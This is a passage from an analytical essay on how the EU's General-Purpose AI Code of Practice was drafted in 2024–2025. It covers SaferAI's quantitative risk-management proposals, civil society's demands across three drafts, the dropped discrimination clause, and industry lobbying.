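The third inquiry, into the code's rules on energy consumption, shows why access to the drafting mattered. A member of Parliament had complained that the code seemed to exempt providers from recording energy use in some circumstances, although the Act requires it. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission replied that it could not amend the code, only decide whether it was adequate as a whole. A group that failed to persuade the chairs therefore could not expect the Commission to correct a clause later.

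### Staying or leaving

Reporters Without Borders, the press freedom organization, left the process on 2 April 2025. Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations* attributes the departure to the lack of safeguards for the right to information and the technology industry's "overwhelming influence". The organization's director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said that the code did not contain a single concrete measure against the dangers AI poses to reliable information, and that his organization would not play the useful idiot. De La Feld (2025), in *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*, reports his words but says the organization left the Act's advisory forum, which is a different body.

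The organization gave up little by leaving at this point, because participants had submitted their final written comments at the end of March and the chairs were about to complete the text on their own. Its departure could still draw public attention to the process and stop the Commission from using its name.

Other groups stayed, some reluctantly. An anonymous civil society representative told the watchdogs that civil society groups allowed the organizers to "rubber stamp" the process by taking part, but that the minimum requirements might drop even lower without them. Companies did not face the same dilemma, because the code would have failed if the major providers had refused to sign it. A provider's threat to leave therefore gave the chairs a reason to change the text. Civil society organizations would not be signing the code, so they could not put the same pressure on the chairs by leaving,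 and the chairs would no longer receive their comments.

Safety-focused groups had less reason to leave. The second and third drafts required providers to assess risks such as the loss of human oversight, but listed many risks to fundamental rights and democracy only for "potential consideration". For a group like SaferAI, the remaining argument was over how companies should assess and manage the mandatory risks.

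## SaferAI's risk management proposals and the code's safety chapter

SaferAI wanted AI companies to manage risk the way chemical plants, airlines and nuclear power stations do. In his August 2025 talk, SaferAI's Campos pointed out that these industries have all arrived at much the same procedure, despite their very different hazards. A company identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how harmful it would be, and compares the result with a level of risk fixed in advance. If the risk is above that level, the company takes precautions until it is below. Named people are responsible for each step.

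AI companies already had their own safety policies. METR, an American testing nonprofit, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and the first company policy followed that September. A typical policy names a dangerous capability, such as helping to build a biological weapon, and the precautions the company will take once a model has it. SaferAI mainly complained that the companies did not state how much risk they would accept, so nobody could tell whether the precautions were sufficient.

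Aviation has the kind of regulator-set risk limit that was missing for AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires manufacturers to design aircraft so that catastrophic failures occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

### Tolerance, indicators and thresholds

SaferAI published its alternative, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025), in February 2025. It divides risk management into risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

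Risk identification starts with risks researchers have already described. Testers then look for unknown ones through open-ended red teaming, in which they explore a model without a list of dangers to check. They might discover, for example, that a model can learn dangerous biology from long documents that a user supplies, even if its training data contained none. Next comes risk modelling, which means writing out, step by step, how a capability could lead to harm. Nuclear engineers do this with event trees, which follow the consequences of an initial fault, and fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to its possible causes.

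The analysis depends on three terms:

- The risk tolerance is the level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed, preferably expressed as the probability of a given amount of harm per year. If the harm is hard to quantify, the developer can describe a scenario in words, such as damage to critical infrastructure, and give only its maximum probability in numbers.
- A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable sign of how dangerous the model is, such as its score on a set of hacking tasks.
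- A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable sign of how well the precautions work, such as the number of times a month that users get around the model's safeguards.

Each key risk indicator (KRI) has a threshold. When a model reaches it, the developer must meet a matching key control indicator (KCI) threshold or pause development until it can. The risk tolerance links the two thresholds, because more dangerous capabilities require stronger precautions to keep the risk at the same level. Any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determine the third.

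Campos and colleagues thought regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratically legitimate process. Since no regulator had done so for AI, they wanted companies to set and document their own tolerances in the meantime and consult the public about them.

### A worked example

The paper gives one numerical example, which it calls fictional. If a model solves 60% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, its developer must maintain "security level 3" to keep the probability of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. The security levels come from a report by the research institute RAND. Campos describes level 3 as protection against theft by anyone other than a state, including the company's own employees.

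Campos and colleagues do not show the calculation behind this rule, so the table below illustrates one with invented probabilities. It assumes three steps: criminals steal the model, use it for a major cyberattack, and cause at least $500 million in damage. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the risk for one year.

| Model and security | Theft within a year | Major attack, if stolen | $500 million in damage, if attacked | Yearly risk |
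|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 40%, ordinary security | 20% | 50% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Scores 60%, ordinary security | 20% | 50% | 20% | 2% |
| Scores 60%, stronger security | 5% | 50% | 20% | 0.5% |

The weaker model's risk stays well below the 1% tolerance even with ordinary security. The stronger model's risk exceeds it, so the developer sets the capability threshold at a score of 60%, or somewhat lower to be safe. Dividing the tolerance by the other two probabilities gives 1% ÷ (50% × 20%) = 10%, so safeguards must keep the yearly probability of theft below 10%.

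Nobody can measure the probability of theft directly, so the developer needs a substitute, such as an outside audit confirming security level 3. In this example, experts believe level 3 reduces the probability of theft to 5%, which leaves a margin.

If the developer could not improve its security, it would have to limit the model's capabilities until an attack had less than a 10% chance of causing the damage. Campos and colleagues consider this the usual case because few safeguards exist against the gravest risks.

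A full calculation would add other scenarios, such as criminals using the model through the company's own service. Campos and colleagues compare the tolerance to a budget that a developer can divide among the capabilities it wants to build.

### The cycle in the code

In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the nine chairs and vice-chairs responsible for safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) adopted a similar cycle. According to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a provider identifies its model's systemic risks, analyses them, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete the cycle before placing the model on the market, and run lighter tests throughout development.

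Campos said in his talk that the code had "largely improved upon" SaferAI's framework. He did not claim that the chairs had taken the cycle from SaferAI, and the dates make that unlikely. The AI Office had already organized the working groups around similar steps, and the chairs had published two drafts before SaferAI's paper appeared. The cycle is also not unique to SaferAI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which SaferAI staff wrote with researchers from Oxford and elsewhere, takes its structure from ISO 31000, a general international standard for risk management. The individual commitments are therefore better evidence of where the chairs got their ideas.

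| | SaferAI, February 2025 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scenarios | Step by step, with estimates for the steps | An "appropriate" number and level of detail |
| Risk estimation | Probability in numbers; severity in numbers or words | Probability and severity, both in numbers or words |
| Acceptance criteria | A tolerance, linked to KRI and KCI thresholds | Measurable tiers of capability, which the provider must justify |
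| Security | A measurable level, confirmed by outside auditors | A goal set by the provider; outside reviews if its own expertise is inadequate |
| Reporting | An internal risk register, plus public disclosure of risks | A report to the AI Office; a public summary where necessary |
| Responsibility | Risk owners, a chief risk officer, board oversight, audit | Much the same roles, adapted to the company |

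Campos calls the duty to write risk scenarios "a very big deal". He says that almost every company's framework referred only vaguely to biological or cyber threats, and that only Meta described the events it feared. Without a scenario, an outsider cannot judge whether a threshold is too high. SaferAI had asked for such scenarios, but nuclear engineers had used them for decades, and cybersecurity specialists have a similar practice called "threat modelling". The chairs could have taken the idea from any of these sources.

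The chapter also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which closely resembles SaferAI's open-ended red teaming. This requirement is less likely to have come from company frameworks, since SaferAI later found that most of them had almost no commitments to look for unknown risks.

The code requires providers to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The chairs did not need an outside proposal for this, because the AI Act already defines risk in those terms. SaferAI's distinctive demand was for numerical probabilities, which the chairs did not adopt. Under the code, a provider may give a range of percentages, but it may also call a risk "moderate" or enter it in a matrix as unlikely but high in impact. Campos presented the measure as allowing ranges or orders of magnitude at first, but the adopted text is more lenient, because an estimate can consist entirely of words.

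The code's acceptance criteria are closer to the companies' frameworks than to SaferAI's. For each of the four risks that every signatory must assess, such as cyberattacks, the provider defines tiers by what a model can do, and may also include estimates of risk. In June 2025, a month before the final text, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) described tiers based on expected harm instead. Four of its authors worked at SaferAI, and the paper came out of a meeting at the Oxford initiative to which Marta Ziosi, one of the vice-chairs, belonged. The chairs could easily have known of this approach, but they kept capabilities as the basis for the tiers.

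They did add a duty to justify why the tiers keep the risk acceptable, and a safety margin for errors such as tests that miss some of what a model can do. A provider could use a risk tolerance as its justification, but the code does not require it to. Unlike the aviation regulator, the code does not set a common level of acceptable risk. Each provider chooses its own criteria, which Campos and colleagues had accepted only as a temporary arrangement.

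The rule on stopping is stricter. A provider may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, much as SaferAI had proposed. Campos thought this would stop Anthropic from using temporary safeguards when its long-term ones were not ready, which its policy at the time allowed.

The security commitment draws most on RAND's work. Providers must protect their models against insiders and non-state attackers. The glossary describes these attackers as comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Campos considers this "essentially" security level 3. The chapter names the RAND report, which SaferAI also used, as possible guidance. The commitment also exceeds what the most cautious company had promised. By Campos's account, Anthropic removed insider threats from the corresponding level of its own policy ten days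 before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. However, the code exempts any model less capable than one whose parameters the public can already download.

Model reports are a stricter version of the system cards that companies publish about new models, sometimes well after release, as Google did with Gemini 2.5. The AI Office must receive the report by the time the model goes on the market. The office can allow up to 15 more working days if the provider is acting in good faith and sends an interim report. In the report, the provider must explain why the risks are acceptable and what could invalidate that conclusion. The provider must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can check whether the reported results are plausible. Campos credited the AI Office with the idea of random samples.

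SaferAI's paper and the code are most alike on responsibility within the company. Both assign ownership of a risk to the executives whose work creates it, monitoring to a different executive, oversight to a board committee, and checks to auditors. Both also call for a "tone" from the top that encourages caution. But banks and other industries already divided roles this way, often calling it "three lines of defence", so the similarity does not prove that the chairs relied on SaferAI. Campos said this was one of the parts that surprised him most, because it went so far beyond the companies' practice, which makes it unlikely that SaferAI had secured the wording.

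### The ratings

SaferAI also put pressure on companies by grading their policies. It published its first ratings on 2 October 2024, two days after drafting of the code began, and Chow (2024) reported them in Time magazine in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that new ratings came out in July 2025, a week after the final code, so only the first round could have influenced the drafting.

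The fullest account, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), scored 12 company frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice in the group on each criterion would have scored 54%, so known methods could have made up much of the shortfall. The gap between these combined best practices and the median company was largest in governance, at 75% against 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

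Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Several used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them.

Stelling and colleagues derived their criteria from SaferAI's own framework, so a low score means that a company's policy differs from that framework, not necessarily that its products are more dangerous. They also graded written commitments, not what companies did. SaferAI had a conflict of interest because it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that it then rated alongside the others. Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for each of the 780 scores, which makes the scores easier to check but does not remove the conflict.

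The ratings show that most of the companies' policies had little on governance, so the chairs are unlikely to have simply copied the code's governance rules from them.

AI companies' frameworks still typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). xAI is a partial exception. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that xAI had adopted quantitative thresholds but had not specified which safeguards would follow if a model crossed them. In SaferAI's terms, it had set KRI thresholds without the matching KCI thresholds. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found fuller frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as American and European deadlines approached, though some still lacked quantitative thresholds or truly independent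 audits.

### Standards and the "state of the art"

SaferAI also takes part in writing European standards. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists SaferAI representatives among the national delegations at a November 2025 meeting of JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the meeting.

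This work has had little direct effect on GPAI models so far. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* says that the committee's risk management standard supports Article 9 of the Act, which covers high-risk systems. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. The standard-setters therefore left that decision to companies, as the chairs did.

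The code's wording gives SaferAI a more direct way to get its methods adopted. In several places the code requires providers to use methods that are at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond the best practice that providers already accept. Campos expected the AI Office could ask companies to adopt a good new method within 8 to 12 months of its publication, so a research group would no longer have to persuade each company separately.

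It remains unsettled who decides what counts as state of the art. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026), an April memo, addresses this question. Its co-writers included Marta Ziosi and staff of SaferAI, Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute. The Future Society's summary, published under the same title (2026), describes their answer as a continuing process driven by "the broader expert ecosystem". This would give the co-writers' own organizations a part in defining companies' duties. The alternatives also have drawbacks, because companies would have an interest in setting the standard low, and the AI Office may not have enough staff to follow all the research.

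### Can anyone estimate these probabilities?

Aircraft manufacturers can draw on decades of flights and records of failed parts, but nobody has comparable data on criminals who steal an advanced AI model and cause $500 million in damage with it. Experts have to guess, and the criminals can change their methods in response to new safeguards. Multiplying several guesses also multiplies their errors. In the third row of the worked example, the yearly risk is 0.5%. If each of the three probabilities were really twice as high, the risk would be 4%, and if each were half as high, it would be about 0.06%. The 1% tolerance lies between these figures, so the developer could not know whether it had kept to the limit. A company that wants to release a model could also choose guesses that bring the risk below 1%.

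Campos and colleagues concede that existing methods cannot rigorously show that a set of safeguards keeps the risk below the tolerance, and that researchers do not yet understand in detail how AI would cause harm in the real world.

They reply that a company cannot avoid judging how much risk to accept by leaving out the number. When it releases a model with certain safeguards, it accepts some level of risk, but outsiders cannot see that level. Experts can also make their guesses more disciplined. In a Delphi survey, for example, they give separate estimates, see the group's answers and then revise their own. Campos and colleagues suggest using such a survey to find out which tasks a model would have to solve before it raised a criminal group's chance of success by ten percentage points.

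Campos would accept rough estimates at first, such as a 1% to 10% chance that, with given safeguards, someone will misuse a model to kill more than a thousand people. He thinks even a range this wide would be valuable to governments. He believes that some companies already make such estimates internally but withhold them for fear of bad publicity, which slows the development of better methods.

This is a strong case for making companies write down their estimates. In the worked example, a security specialist could challenge the 5% probability of theft without disputing the other figures, whereas a general assurance that the model is safe leaves nothing specific to challenge. It is a weaker case for a legally binding numerical limit, because a regulator could not easily punish a company for exceeding 1% when honest estimates range from far below that figure to well above it.

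The chairs' decision to require an estimate but leave its form open is therefore reasonable for now. But two providers could both call a risk "moderate" when one considers it ten times as likely as the other. The AI Office receives the full model reports and could ask the providers what they mean. The public sees at most a summary, and Campos doubted that the summaries would include the estimates.

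## What civil society asked for in the first three drafts

The code requires providers to assess and reduce only the risks it lists, so participants in the drafting argued over which risks to include. They also argued over outside testing, whistleblowers, publication and copyright. The chairs released three drafts for comment, on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025.

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) was little more than an outline. The chairs had started work only in October, and they left many questions open for participants, including how to treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) filled in much of the detail and explained most of the changes in boxes. The boxes record what providers and other participants had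 asked for but don't name them. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) was simpler, with 18 commitments, 16 of them only for providers of models with systemic risk.

| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory risks | Six, including large-scale discrimination | Five, including "large-scale, illegal discrimination" | A list without discrimination, which became optional |
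| External evaluation before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Only for risks that meet certain conditions | Required unless the model is sufficiently safe |
| Whistleblowers | Reporting channels and protection | The main duties of the EU whistleblowing directive | No retaliation for informing the authorities about systemic risks |
| Publication | Safety framework and model reports, with redactions | The framework, and model reports or similar documents | Information the public needs for assessing and reducing risks |
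| Copyright | Respect for opt-outs, no crawling of pirate sites, checks on datasets | Eleven measures, some stricter and some looser | Six measures |

### External evaluation

Under the first draft, providers would have brought in independent experts to test their most capable models before release. The chairs did not define how much testing was "sufficient", and they asked participants when outside testing might be unnecessary or counterproductive.

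Some participants wanted stricter rules, while others wanted external evaluation to be entirely voluntary. According to the chairs' explanation in the second draft, providers argued that the field of outside assessors was still immature. They also feared that the rule would become a system of prior approval, in which a company could not release a model without outside agreement.

The chairs' compromise in December would have required an outside assessor for a particular risk only if the provider could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. A provider might lack these because, for example, the test required knowledge relevant to national security. A provider whose new model was far better than any other at finding software flaws would thus have needed an outside assessor for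 cyberattacks, but not for biological weapons if the model's knowledge of biology was nothing new and the provider had its own experts.

A provider that looked for an assessor in good faith and found none could do the assessment itself and explain why. A provider that did find one could reject the assessor's conclusions, as long as it recorded the disagreement in its report to the AI Office. The assessor therefore had no power to stop a release, though its conclusions could embarrass the company.

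Few participants had objected to testing after release, and the chairs expanded that part. Providers of closed models would offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against researchers who tested a model in good faith and followed agreed rules. The chairs suggested that researchers get access within 30 days of a request and be free to publish 60 days after notifying the company.

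In March the chairs changed the draft to require outside assessment before release unless a model was sufficiently safe. The change may be smaller than it looks, because a provider with good evidence of safety could avoid the assessment under either draft.

### The expert survey

Researchers from FLI, GovAI and two universities released evidence in favour of outside checks on the same day as the first draft. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts which measures would reduce the risks of the largest models. They drew up a list from the literature, piloted 37 measures with 15 people at an AI safety conference in California, and cut the list to 27. They then invited 303 experts, chosen for their publications, their positions or colleagues' recommendations, and 76 replied.

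The experts rated each measure on a five-point scale against four risks that the AI Act mentions: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias and discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They also picked the ten measures they thought would work best together. Three measures did best in both the ratings and the selections.

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective, from the lowest to the highest of the four risks |
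|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70–86% |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 62–87% |

Almost two-thirds of the experts put third-party audits among their ten. Whistleblower protection also did well, with 66–75% agreement.

The sample leaned towards people who were likely to favour such measures. Academics and nonprofit staff made up about 80% of it, and only six of the 76 experts worked in industry. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest they may have missed practical objections as a result.

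A bigger limitation for the dispute over the code is that the experts rated the measures under ideal conditions. Uuk and colleagues told them to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out properly and that a capable regulator supervised them. These assumptions set aside the providers' doubt that audits would be done well so soon. Nearly all the experts (98%) considered audits technically feasible, but they were asked whether the science was good enough, not whether Europe had enough qualified auditors. Some of them also pointed to a lack of standard testing methods. The survey therefore gives decent support for outside audits as a goal but little indication of how soon the code could require them.

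Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the survey, was a vice-chair of the working group on transparency and copyright. According to a note in the paper, the work began before his appointment and was unrelated to it. His group did not handle external evaluation, but at least one of the 13 chairs knew the survey's results well.

### Whistleblowers, publication and copyright

The first draft had only a short passage on whistleblowing. It covered reporting channels and telling employees about an AI Office mailbox for complaints, if the office set one up. Several kinds of participants asked the chairs to spell out the main duties in the EU's whistleblowing directive, and in December the chairs did so for companies with more than 50 employees. These companies would have to offer confidential channels, acknowledge a report within seven days, respond within three months and protect the whistleblower from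 dismissal or harassment.

In March the chairs replaced this list with a promise by companies not to retaliate against any worker who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, and to remind workers of the mailbox once a year. The directive binds companies whether or not the code repeats it, so this was less of a retreat than it looks. The new promise was also broader in one way, because the Act applies the directive to reports of infringements, and an engineer may discover that a model is dangerous before anyone has broken a rule.

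Providers had more success in limiting what they had to publish. In November the chairs wanted them to publish their safety frameworks and their reports on each model, leaving out sensitive details. Providers replied that publishing the reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. In December the chairs allowed them to publish a model card or system card instead, as most already did. The third draft limited publication to what was "necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks", so a provider could argue that the public did not need a particular document.

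The chairs also relaxed the deadline for sending model reports to the AI Office. In the first draft, the report was due before the company decided to release the model. Providers again feared a system of prior approval, so the chairs moved the deadline to the day of release and only encouraged companies to send the report two weeks earlier.

EU copyright law allows companies to copy works to analyse them, including for AI training, if they have lawful access and the rightsholder has not opted out. The drafts dealt with how hard a company must look for an opt-out. All providers would at least have to obey robots.txt, a file that lists which pages of a website automated programs should not visit.

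In December the chairs strengthened some copyright rules and weakened others. Companies would now have to make their best efforts to keep models from reproducing works from the training data. All but small companies would also have to accept complaints from rightsholders, which the chairs had only encouraged in November. The November draft had required companies that run a search engine to make sure that a website which blocked their AI crawler did not become harder to find in search results, but the December draft only encouraged this.

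Industry wanted looser wording on opt-outs. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobby paper on the second draft filed in the German parliament's lobby register, called some opt-out methods "unworkable" and asked for a duty of "reasonable efforts" instead. After the third draft, *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, a post on the Computer & Communications Industry Association's Disruptive Competition Project blog, still objected that rightsholders could impose new opt-out methods on AI developers without consulting them.

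### ALLAI's reply to the first draft

ALLAI, the Dutch organization that had opposed exempting developers in 2022, thought the chairs' approach was too narrow. It feared that they were treating risk reduction as a purely technical exercise, and it wanted tests that also looked at effects on fundamental rights and society. It also wanted providers to ask first whether they should build a system at all, which it called "Question 0".

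| ALLAI's request | Second draft |
|---|---|
| Add seven systemic risks | None became mandatory; reliance on a small number of models joined the risks to consider |
| Drop the category of "substantial" systemic risk | Kept |
| Apply equally strict safety rules to small companies | Simpler compliance for small companies, where appropriate |
| Explain what "best-in-class" tests are | "State-of-the-art" tests instead |
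| Let the public report risks and incidents | Reports from third parties as one optional way to find incidents |
| Make "trustworthy" AI the aim, including in the title | The word appeared in a guiding principle, not in the title |

The changes toward what ALLAI wanted were small, and any of them could have been prompted by another of the more than 350 replies to the first draft. Replacing "best-in-class" with "state-of-the-art" did little to address ALLAI's objection, because it had found both terms too vague.

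Some of the seven risks were also difficult to fit into the code. ALLAI's list included job losses, environmental damage, large-scale unfair competition and the danger that AI companies would become "too big to fail". A provider can test whether its model writes malicious software, but no test of the model would show whether the company has become too important to the economy. In December, the chairs set the criterion that a systemic risk should be one a model provider can meaningfully assess.

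ALLAI was more convincing on small companies. The chairs' leniency towards them made sense for paperwork, but ALLAI had good reason to want testing and safeguards to depend only on the model, because a model that can help to build a weapon is no less dangerous when a start-up develops it.

### The discrimination clause

In the first draft, the chairs described the sixth systemic risk in one line, as large-scale illegal discrimination against "individuals, communities, or societies". In the earlier hiring example, a language model might mark down job applicants with foreign names. If thousands of employers used software built on that model, its provider would have had to treat the bias as a systemic risk.

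The chairs kept discrimination on the mandatory list in December but narrowed the definition to discrimination that results from a model's "propensities", meaning its tendencies rather than its skills. Their two examples were the widespread use of models in important automated decisions and models that pass on biases to the many products built on them. They excluded lawful free expression and deliberate misuse. The clause would therefore cover a model that rejected female job applicants unless an employer had instructed it to.

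The second draft also gave the criteria the chairs had used to choose the mandatory risks. Discrimination met some of them easily, since the Act names fundamental rights and researchers already had ways to measure bias. It fit other criteria badly, because the chairs looked for harm that spreads quickly, sets off further harm, cannot be undone or comes from a small number of people or events. Those criteria describe a cyberattack or an epidemic better than many separate unfair decisions about jobs and loans. The AI Office added a note that the list of risks might belong in the Office's guidelines instead of the code. The criteria and the note had already weakened the case for the clause before the chairs removed it.

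The rules on serious incidents show a similar tendency. The Act counts a breach of fundamental rights obligations as a serious incident, alongside deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and serious damage to property or the environment. In December the chairs asked companies to focus on incidents that were easier to identify, and gave examples from every category except fundamental rights.

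Industry pressed for a list of risks that would leave little room for discrimination. The lobby paper on the second draft asked that the list cover risks that providers could effectively reduce "at the model level". On this view, discrimination is mainly the responsibility of the firm that sells the hiring software and the employer who uses it. But this reasoning would also justify leaving out cyberattacks, which depend on what a user does with the model. And only the provider can examine the training data or retrain the model, as critics of the Council's exemption had argued in 2023.

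In the third draft, the chairs moved risks to fundamental rights into Appendix 1.2, a list of risks "for potential consideration". A provider could consider discrimination, decide it was not a systemic risk of its model, and do no further work on it.

### The letters to Commissioner Virkkunen

The move provoked two letters to Virkkunen. The first, from politicians who had negotiated the AI Act, became public on 25 March, two weeks after the third draft. A coalition of civil society groups and academics then sent the second, *Civil society's urgent warning*. Its signatories included Article 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the children's rights group 5Rights, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe and the European Writers' Council, as well as The Future Society and Pour Demain.

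The coalition asked the Commission to return fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to the main list of systemic risks. Its most important argument was that the code's parts depend on each other, so outside assessors would examine only the risks that the provider had selected. If the provider had not selected discrimination, they would test the model for other dangers but not for how it treats job applicants. A firm selling hiring software built on the model might then ask the provider for information about bias and find that it had none.

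The coalition used the word "downgrading" for all these risks, but it fits discrimination better than child sexual abuse material. Discrimination had been mandatory in both earlier drafts, while the chairs had never made child sexual abuse material mandatory. It was the subject of an open question in November and an additional risk to consider in December, so its position changed little in March.

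The coalition also answered the reasons it had heard for the change. One came from the chairs, who wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The coalition replied that only one of the frameworks the chairs had cited dealt meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that Meta's and Google's did not mention bias. This objection is strong because a code that covers only the risks companies have already chosen to address cannot correct what they have left out.

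Another reason was that risks to fundamental rights show up more clearly in finished products than in models. The coalition pointed out that the Act makes providers responsible for systemic risks throughout a model's life, regardless of other companies' duties. It added that these risks are linked to how a provider trains and adjusts its model. It also noted that MLCommons, an engineering consortium, had already published a list of hazards for general-purpose models.

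The politicians' letter gave the coalition support from people who had written the law. By the coalition's account, the senders included Parliament's lead negotiators from several parties and the Spanish presidency, which had represented the governments in the final 2023 talks. They argued that the Act already defines when a risk is significant, and that the chairs should not narrow the definition further by severity. Their view carries political weight but does not settle the legal question. A court would interpret the text that Parliament and the Council adopted, and negotiators may remember a compromise in the way that suits them.

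### Did the drafts go beyond the Act?

Companies argued that the chairs were adding duties to the law. A code of practice exists to show how a provider can comply with the AI Act, so in their view it cannot require more than the Act does. The lobby paper on the second draft accused the chairs of reviving ideas that lawmakers had "debated and rejected". The Disruptive Competition Project added that if signing the code brings extra duties, a company is better off refusing to sign, and the code fails.

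This argument works better for some duties than for others. The Disruptive Competition Project said that the negotiators had explicitly rejected mandatory external assessments. The negotiators did leave out the certification by outside auditors that FLI had wanted, but under FLI's plan a provider could not have released a model without a certificate, whereas under the chairs' drafts it could release one against the assessor's advice. The Act requires providers to evaluate their models but doesn't specify who must do it, and Recital 114 mentions both internal and independent external testing, "as appropriate". The chairs relied on this recital, and their December compromise is a reasonable reading of that phrase.

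The complaint about duties during a model's development is weaker, because Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from development. Providers had a better case against having to publish their risk assessments, because Article 55 requires them only to assess risks and report serious incidents to the authorities. The chairs also conceded the most on this point.

The discrimination clause is harder to assess because the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A small, old model can discriminate against job applicants as badly as a new one, so it is hard to call discrimination specific to advanced capabilities. The chairs had made this objection easier to raise in December by attributing the risk to a model's tendencies. The Disruptive Competition Project made a similar argument against listing "harmful manipulation", but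 the chairs kept it.

The coalition answered that Article 51 also covers models whose impact is equivalent to that of high-impact capabilities. But Article 51 determines which models belong in the upper tier, not which risks their providers must assess. Recital 110, which the coalition also cited, supports its case better because it lists harmful bias and discrimination among the possible systemic risks. A recital cannot override a definition, but this one shows that lawmakers saw no contradiction between the definition and that list. It is also plausible that employers and banks will hand more decisions to a model as it becomes more capable, so that a single bias can harm more people. The Act therefore allowed the chairs to make the assessment of discrimination risks mandatory, though it is less clear that it required them to.

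### Shared demands and different priorities

Safety-focused and rights-focused groups agreed on more than their labels suggest. Both wanted people outside the companies to test models and see the results. A company has an interest in finding its own model safe, whether the danger is a cyberattack or a biased hiring program. Uuk and colleagues counted discrimination among their four systemic risks, although FLI is known mainly for its concern with catastrophes. The Future Society and Pour Demain signed the coalition's letter, although neither works chiefly on discrimination or child protection. FLI, SaferAI, Interface and the Centre for Future Generations are not among the signatories, but that does not mean they disagreed, since many participants also sent the chairs their own comments.

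Safety-focused and rights-focused groups differed more in what they still had to win. All three drafts listed loss of human control over AI, a major concern of safety-focused groups, as a mandatory risk, so these groups could spend their time on the quality of tests, the independence of assessors and the level of acceptable risk. Rights-focused groups had to defend their main concerns' place on the list and, after March, try to get them restored.

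The Future Society and Pour Demain signed the letter and so rejected the shorter list, at least in public. A safety-focused group could have had a reason to accept it. Each additional mandatory risk meant more work for providers, and the chairs needed providers to sign the code. A group that cared most about biological weapons might have preferred strict rules on a few risks to weaker rules on many.

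## The closing round and the final code, April to August 2025

Participants had until 30 March 2025 to comment on the third draft, in which the chairs admitted that the text was not yet as clear and coherent as they wanted the final version to be. The Act set a deadline of 2 May for the code, and the European Commission promised it for May in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The Commission published no further draft, and the final text appeared on 10 July, more than two months late, as Agence Europe noted in *‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’ unveiled in extremis by European Commission*.

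Missing the deadline had no immediate legal effect, because the duties for GPAI models did not begin until 2 August. But it left companies only 23 days to study the code before then.

For *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*, Jahangir (2025) interviewed Luca Bertuzzi, who covers AI for the regulatory news service MLex. Bertuzzi blamed the Act's unrealistic timetable, which members of Parliament had pushed for. The Commission was also short of senior staff. It had spent almost a year looking for a manager for its AI safety unit and had not yet found a lead scientist.

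### The charge of privileged access

On 30 June, ten days before the final code was published, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies "privileged access". It alleged that these companies had bilateral meetings and "exclusive access to the latest version of the text", and that they were pressing for a weaker code.

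The allegation about the text is more serious. The AI Office had announced the provider workshops openly, and everyone could read the drafts discussed there. But if only companies see a later version, they can object to particular sentences while the chairs can still change them, and a children's rights group can only repeat its comments on a draft that the chairs may have rewritten.

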